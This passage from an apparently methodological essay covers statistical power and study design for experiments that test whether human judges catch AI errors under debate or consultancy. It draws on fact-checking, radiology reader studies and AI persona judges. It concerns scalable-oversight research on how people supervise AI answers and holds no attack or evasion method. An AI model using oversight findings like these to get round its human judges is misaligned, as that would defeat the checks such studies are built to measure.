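Many combinations of corrected errors and rejected right answers could produce the control group's 74% accuracy. For example, judges could have corrected 5% of the errors and rejected 3% of the right answers, or corrected 50% and rejected 18%. Also, correcting eight percentage points more of the errors would raise overall accuracy by only two points.

With 12 questions, any estimate about errors is imprecise. If the effect of the research questions has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error can't fall below 20/√12 = 5.8 points, and the study can't detect an effect smaller than about 16 points with 80% power, even with unlimited judges. Comparing the effect on the model's errors with the effect on its right answers is harder still, because the question term of the variance becomes τ_K² × (1/12 + 1/36) = τ_K²/9, as if the study had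 nine questions.

Such variation seems likely. Experts read the six research questions for each of the model's 12 errors and marked the ones likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They approved 28 of the 72, between one and four per error. They approved 10 of 18 in surgery but only 4 of 18 in Lojban. Three errors per subject are too few to show whether the research questions helped in surgery and failed in Lojban.

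Study 1 had 48 questions that the model got wrong, and each judge answered one of them. Judges were right in 72 of these 192 sessions (38%). In an exploratory analysis, those who had read arguments for both answers did better (p < 0.001). If the test treated sessions as independent, the gap must have been at least about 23 percentage points. This is the most encouraging result in either study, but averaging over all the questions largely hides it.

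But it overstates how well judges caught errors. In 20 of the 72 successful sessions, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40 others, judges got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. If the answer is static, as in Study 2, the model cannot change it during the session.

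Wrong answers become more expensive to collect as models improve. Detecting a ten-point effect on how often judges catch errors takes at least 32 wrong answers if the effect varies by 20 points between questions. Collecting 32 takes about 128 questions with a model that is right 75% of the time, and about 320 with one that is right 90% of the time. At $267 per question, each wrong answer would cost about $1,070 with the first model and $2,670 with the second.

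Making the adviser wrong half of the time, as standard consultancy does, gives equal statistical power for right and wrong advice, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. They avoided this design because they wanted to know how judges treat an answer that the model actually gives, when the judges have good reason to trust it. A planner could instead discard some of the questions the model gets right, but telling judges that the model is right most of the time might then mislead them about how much to trust it.

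### Finding errors through the model's own confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a method that would make errors cheaper to find. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that matched the most common one.

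The model was right on 88% of all 1,918 sentences but on only 61% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. Those 280 are 15% of the sentences but contain nearly half of its errors. A planner could therefore ask the model first and pay experts to settle only the low-confidence questions. On these figures, finding one error would take about 2.5 expert answers instead of 8. The results would apply only to questions on which the model is unsure, and its confident errors may be more dangerous.

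Jain and colleagues showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to ten separate groups of about 72 raters. Without help, raters were right on 69% of the 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73% (p = 0.023), while most other versions made no significant difference.

Splitting the results by whether the fact-checker was right explains why. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on sentences it got right, but they did significantly worse than raters without help on sentences it got wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When raters saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the fact-checker was right, and rose slightly, from 62% to 64%, where it was wrong.

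This design had the opposite weakness to Study 2. If raters' skill varies by 10 points and the benefit of help varies by 20 points between sentences, the limited number of raters contributes 1.7 points to the standard error and the 280 sentences contribute 1.2. Adding raters would have helped more than adding sentences, and so would having each rater work in both conditions.

Raters also improved with practice, and in a later round their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer helped them (p = 0.65), and showing them the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made them significantly worse. A larger first round would have estimated the benefit of evidence for beginners more precisely, but would not have shown that this benefit disappears with practice.

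### Two p-values for one comparison

Recchia and colleagues also measured how far judges in Study 2 moved towards the correct answer between their first and final probabilities. In log-odds, the average move was 1.00 with the research questions and 1.17 without. A t-test on judges' averages gave p = 0.09 for this difference, while a mixed model gave p = 0.010.

The two analyses agree on the size of the difference, at about −0.16, but not on its standard error. In the t-test, judges' average moves have standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.51, so the standard error is

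√(0.46²/53 + 0.51²/53) = 0.094.

The mixed model reports 0.060. It leaves out nine judges, but a version with all 106 gave the same pattern.

The model lets some judges be better than others throughout, but assumes that, apart from the effect of the research questions, all judges move by the same amount. If that were true, only session noise would make their average moves differ. The residual standard deviation of about 1.45, worked out earlier from the reported standard errors, would then give judges' averages over 48 questions a spread of

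√(2 × 1.45² / 48) = 0.30,

where the 2 is there because each move is the difference between two noisy probabilities. The actual spread was about 0.49, and with 106 judges, chance would rarely push a true value of 0.30 above 0.35. So judges really did differ in how far they moved, with a standard deviation of about √(0.49² − 0.30²) = 0.39.

That missing variation explains the gap between the two p-values. Adding it to the model would raise the standard error from 0.060 to about 0.095 and bring the p-value close to 0.09. The benchmark of 0.30 is, if anything, too high, because the model treats differences between questions as noise. Judges moved further on some questions than on others, but this shifts every judge's average equally.

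The t-test is therefore the better guide for these 48 questions. Neither analysis allows the effect of the research questions to vary between questions. If it varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, the standard error for new questions would be about 0.11 and the p-value about 0.15. A model that covers both kinds of variation is

log-odds ~ group × time + (1 + time | judge) + (1 + group × time | question).

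Whether a simpler model is enough depends on the comparison. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compares the accuracy of 363 people with different kinds of AI support, using random intercepts for participants and items. If each person has only one kind of support and gives one final answer per item, a participant intercept captures the differences between people that affect the comparison. Study 2 needed more than a participant intercept because it measured a change. In both designs, a model whose only item effects are intercepts assumes that the help is equally useful on every item.

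### The difference between recruitment waves

Study 2 recruited judges in two waves. The 67 judges in the first wave did worse with the research questions on all three main measures, while the 39 in the second showed no significant difference on any of them.

| | With research questions | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, wave 1 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Accuracy, wave 2 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
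| Move towards the correct answer, wave 1 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
| Move towards the correct answer, wave 2 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

Between the waves, the researchers added the $15 bonus for correct answers and explicitly allowed judges to spend more than 20 minutes on a question. They suggest these changes may have encouraged judges to work more thoroughly and hidden any harm from the research questions, though they note that the second wave had less statistical power.

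The data don't establish that the effect changed between waves. The research questions changed movement towards the correct answer by −0.27 in the first wave and +0.02 in the second. The gap of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.20 (p ≈ 0.15). The same underlying effect can easily produce a significant result in one wave and a non-significant result in the other.

For this comparison, adding judges would have been better than adding questions. Both waves answered the same questions, so if the research questions happened to work badly on one of them, the result would fall in both waves and the effect would largely cancel out. Detecting a gap of 0.29 with 80% power would take nearly four times as many judges. The study would also have to assign them at random to the old or new pay and instructions, since people recruited at different times may differ in other ways.

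## Planning when only a few expert judges are available

Sometimes a planner can't hire more judges at any price. A study of surgery or contract law may need judges with years of training, and perhaps only four to ten of them have the time. With so few judges, the study needs a stricter significance test, and extra sessions soon stop helping.

### The penalty for having few judges

When every judge works under both protocols, the analyst can calculate each judge's gain from debate and run a t-test on these gains. The analyst has to use the same few judges to estimate how much the gains vary. That estimate can easily be too low by chance, so the test uses a higher threshold when there are fewer judges. At the 5% level, the average gain must be at least 2.57 standard errors from zero with 6 judges and 2.09 with 20.

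The multiplier for 80% power also rises above the usual 2.8. The next table assumes that gains vary between judges with a standard deviation (τ_J) of 10 points and sessions and questions are unlimited.

| Judges | Critical value | Multiplier for 80% power | Smallest detectable effect | The same with a multiplier of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 4.26 | 21.3 points | 14.0 points |
| 6 | 2.57 | 3.51 | 14.3 points | 11.4 points |
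| 8 | 2.36 | 3.27 | 11.6 points | 9.9 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 3.15 | 10.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.95 | 6.6 points | 6.3 points |

Going from four judges to six lowers the smallest detectable effect by a third. A study that starts with ten judges needs about ten more to get the same reduction.

A planner with six judges can't spare enough of them for a useful pilot, so the planner has to estimate τ_J partly by judgment. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest imagining the distribution of individual effects before choosing an average. If the planner thinks 95% of qualified judges would gain between −10 and +30 points from debate, the average is 10 points and τ_J is the 40-point range divided by 3.92, or about 10 points.

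### When more sessions stop helping

Suppose a study has six judges, τ_J is 10 points, and an existing dataset supplies different questions for each judge. Differences between questions then add to the noise in single sessions, which has a total variance of 0.15. With m sessions per judge, the variance of the estimated protocol effect is

0.01/6 + 0.60/(6m).

| Sessions per judge | Hours per judge, at 20 minutes each | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
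|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 8.2 points | 29 points |
| 40 | 13 | 6.5 points | 23 points |
| 80 | 27 | 5.4 points | 19 points |
| 160 | 53 | 4.8 points | 17 points |
| Unlimited | | 4.1 points | 14 points |

With six judges, going from 80 to 160 sessions each adds 27 hours of work per judge and lowers the smallest detectable effect by only two points. Adding two judges would help slightly more, even if the total stayed at 480 sessions. Eight judges doing 60 sessions each could detect an effect of about 16 points. If the true effect were ten points, six judges could never give more than about 50% power.

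### How radiologists divide the work

Radiology has the same shortage of experts. To compare two imaging methods, researchers ask several radiologists, called readers, to interpret scans from the same patients, called cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that calculates how many readers and cases a study needs.

Their example uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display, with 114 patients. The outcome is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of healthy and diseased patients. For 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05, the program gives these numbers:

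| Readers | Cases | Total readings, both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 | more than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total work hardly changes between five and eight readers, so a planner can choose a number in that range based on what readers and cases cost. With three readers, even 2,000 cases are not enough because, as *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* shows using the same data, doubling the cases halves the error variance but leaves the variation between readers unchanged.

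Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for drawing conclusions about readers in general. Four is a minimum for a believable sample and doesn't guarantee enough statistical power. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* reviewed 79 studies of how well readers agree and found a median of just 4 readers and 47 patients. Only ten of the studies justified their sample size.

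Oversight studies need more questions than these figures indicate because a judge, unlike a radiologist reading a scan, can't decide the same question with both methods.

### Results that apply only to these judges

A planner can treat the judges as fixed, which removes variation between judges from the standard error. In Hillis and Schartz's example, this reduces the number of cases needed with five readers from 213 to 126. For six judges with 80 sessions each, it reduces the standard error from 5.4 to 3.5 points and the smallest detectable effect from 19 to 10 points.

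This choice makes sense if the six judges are the people who will actually supervise the system, such as a company's own review team. Hillis and Schartz also recommend it as a first step for studies with fewer than four readers. But the result applies only to those six judges. If debate had no average benefit among all qualified judges, this analysis would still produce a significant result about 20% of the time.

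Another option is to test each judge separately and report every result as a replication. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, use the number of significant results to estimate prevalence, the share of the population that would show a significant effect in the same experiment. If four of five people, or six of ten, show a significant effect, the prevalence is probably at least 25%.

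Prevalence, the proportion of people who show an effect, can be high even when the average effect is zero. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated 50 people from a population whose average effect was zero. With 500 trials each, 32 of the 50 had significant effects, some positive and some negative. An oversight study should therefore count judges who do significantly better with debate separately from those who do significantly worse.

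Testing each judge separately also produces more false alarms. Holcombe (2021) points out in *When Average is Over* that the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of participants. With six judges and a 5% test for each, that chance is 26% if debate makes no difference to any of them.

The main obstacle is how much data each judge must supply. With the same session noise, detecting a ten-point gain with 80% power would take about 470 sessions per judge, or 157 hours at 20 minutes per session. A 20-point gain would take about 118 sessions, so testing each judge separately is realistic only for large effects or very short sessions.

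### When sessions can replace judges

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has often relied on a few people who each complete many trials. Defenders of this design argue that it measures each person precisely and that each new person replicates the whole experiment. Holcombe notes that Ebbinghaus, Weber and Fechner made lasting discoveries this way in the nineteenth century, largely by testing themselves.

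Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Holcombe imagines a psychologist who samples souls in Dante's Hell, half frozen and half in boiling fire, and reports a comfortable average of 21°C. A larger sample would only make that average more precise.

*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* generally favours adding people, but it also gives a statistical argument for using many trials. Adding people has little advantage when single trials vary much more than people do. The paper argues that this is common in cognitive tasks because everyone's true effect probably has the same direction. If nobody has a negative effect and the average is small, people can't differ very much.

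If judges' gains are roughly normal and nearly all positive, their standard deviation can be at most about half their average. With an average gain of 10 points, τ_J would be at most about 5 points instead of 10. To detect that gain with 80% power, 20 judges would need about 29 sessions each, 10 judges would need 79, and 6 judges would need 253. Going from 20 judges to 10 would raise the total number of sessions by only about a third, but going down to 6 would require about 2.6 times as many sessions as with 20.

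#### Does debate help every judge?

The argument fails if debate helps some judges and harms others. A judge who is good at questioning a single consultant might be confused by two advisers who contradict each other.

Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, expect an effect to run in the same direction for everyone in some tasks but not in others. They think everyone is probably slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour, which is the effect measured by the Stroop task. But they also describe research on the truth effect, in which most people find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, while a minority find it less believable. Judging a debate involves deciding which claims to believe, so it may be closer to the truth effect than to the Stroop task.

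A test for a shared direction compares three models of the individual effects: they can be positive or negative, they vary but are all positive, or they are all the same. The R function quid calculates the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over another.

In one set of Stroop data from 121 people, nine seemed to have a reversed effect. These reversals were probably noise, since the data favoured by about 6 to 1 a model in which everyone has a positive effect over one that allowed reversals. In another experiment, 58 people judged which way a pattern was tilted. They were faster on average with slight tilts to the right, but the data favoured real reversals by about 1,700 to 1.

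The function is designed for continuous measures such as response times. An analyst could apply it to judges' stated probabilities, or write a logistic version for right and wrong verdicts.

Either way, the test needs many trials per judge. Rouder and Haaf suggest about 100 trials per person in each condition. Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, found in simulations that at least 200 were needed when people really differed and noise was moderate to high. They advise researchers to simulate their own design instead of following a rule.

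Relative to the effect being measured, verdicts are about as noisy as the response times behind the rule of 100. Rouder and Haaf assume a typical effect of 50 milliseconds and trial noise with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, a ratio of one to four. A ten-point protocol effect with session noise of 39 points has nearly the same ratio. If each judge completed 100 debates and 100 consultancies, the standard error of each judge's estimated gain would be about 5.5 points. At 20 minutes per session, the 200 sessions would take each judge about 67 hours.

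Even perfect measurements of six judges couldn't show that debate helps everyone. If debate harmed one judge in ten, a sample of six would include none of the harmed judges 53% of the time. The planner would need 29 judges for a 95% chance of including at least one harmed judge. *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity* states that the range of effects in a sample always understates the plausible range in the population. A planner with six judges should therefore treat the claim that debate affects every judge in the same direction as an assumption, and also calculate power without it.

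### Getting more from the same judges

#### Using both protocols

With few judges, it is especially important that each one works under both protocols. In Hillis and Schartz's example, 8 readers who used both imaging methods gave the same power as 20 readers who used one method each, with almost the same number of cases. Splitting six judges whose general skill varies by 13 points into two groups of three would produce a standard error of at least 10.6 points. Using the same judges for both protocols does risk carry-over from one to the other.

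#### Training

Training helps if it makes judges respond more similarly to the protocols. If it lowers τ_J from 10 to 7 points, variation between the six judges adds no more to the standard error than variation between 12 untrained judges would. But the study's result then applies only to people with the same training. The training must also prepare judges equally for both protocols. For example, a course on spotting weak rebuttals could make debate look better than it would with untrained judges.

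#### Choosing questions

The blog post *here are some ways of making your study replicable* (2023) recommends studying the people and situations in which effects are likely to be largest. Similarly, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used 500 cases, half of them malignant, so that readers would not spend most of their time on healthy patients.

An oversight study could use a pilot to remove questions that everyone gets right. Suppose this removes 40% of the questions and debate made no difference on any of them. The average gain rises from 10 to 16.7 points, but τ_J also rises from 10 to 16.7, because every judge's gain grows by the same factor. The study needs fewer sessions but just as many judges, and its result no longer describes the original mix of questions.

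The planner should select questions by their difficulty in the pilot, because selecting those where debate seemed to help most would bias the study towards debate. The planner can also keep every question and use the pilot data to give each judge the same mix of easy and hard questions under both protocols, so that chance differences in difficulty matter less.

#### Adjusting for baseline skill

Testing judges' unaided accuracy is most useful when each judge works under only one protocol. If the test scores correlate at 0.7 with accuracy in the study, adjusting for them removes about half of the variance due to skill.

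When each judge works under both protocols, differences in general skill cancel out without adjusting for scores on a skill test. The scores could still show that weaker judges gain more from debate, but six judges give little evidence of such a pattern. Adjusting for the scores also does not make the average gain for new judges more certain, unless the planner knows how skilled the wider pool is. A screening test taken by many more candidates could show this.

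### Recruiting in stages

A planner who isn't sure how many judges the study needs can recruit in stages to avoid hiring too many. *Power to Detect What?* discusses sequential analysis as an alternative to a conventional power analysis. In sequential analysis, researchers test the data at planned points.

A planner could recruit five judges, test the result, and recruit five more only if it isn't significant. Testing at the 5% level both times would raise the false-positive rate to about 8%. Requiring p < 0.029 at each test keeps it close to 5%. The critical t-value with five judges then rises from 2.78 to about 3.3, so the study will stop early only if the effect looks very large.

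The planner must set the stopping rule before seeing any results. A study that stops early tends to overestimate the effect, and one that continues has slightly less power than an ordinary study with ten judges. The second group of judges should get the same pay and instructions as the first.

### Using less expert judges

Judges with less expertise can test the instructions, find faulty questions and show whether the advisers are persuasive. This saves the experts' time for the main comparison and keeps the questions new to them.

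Researchers can also include both kinds of judge in the main study. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents, because its researchers expected more variation among the residents. Such a study should report results for each group separately, since an overall average depends on how many of each it recruited.

Non-expert judges can give a more precise result, but it may be a biased estimate of experts' average gain. With the same variances as before, 20 non-experts doing 40 sessions each would give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 for six experts doing 80 each. The non-experts' result would be the better estimate for experts only if the two groups' true average gains were within about four points of each other, and six experts are too few to check that reliably.

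### Language models as pilot judges

Language models can judge hundreds of transcripts cheaply, but there is little evidence that they vary in the way human judges do. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with default instructions were right in 69.8% of debates, about the same as the human judges (70.1%). AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right in 78.5%.

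Human judges and default AI judges closely matched in average accuracy, but they may have found different questions hard or gained different amounts from debate. A single model also can't show how much people differ from one another. Giving the model many personas produces variation, but that variation depends on how the researchers write the personas and how strongly the model responds to them. A planner who used this variation as τ_J could choose far too few or too many judges.

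The estimate of session noise from the AI persona judges could also be wrong. If verdicts are independent, their variance is 0.21 at the human judges' accuracy and 0.17 at the persona judges' accuracy, so the estimate would be about a fifth too low. The persona judges' results also can't be used to estimate how human judges tire or learn over 80 sessions.

More recent evidence suggests that even the average effect of debate may differ between humans and AI models. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped humans correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models do so. Stronger models may behave differently, but a planner would need human data to check whether they respond to debate as people do.

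A planner could create an AI persona for each human judge and check whether the personas' gains from debate predict the humans' gains. With six judges, however, the correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant, even if every gain were measured without error. AI judges are safer for jobs that don't depend on human variance, such as testing the software, finding broken transcripts and flagging questions that may be too easy. A few people should check the flagged questions before the planner removes them.
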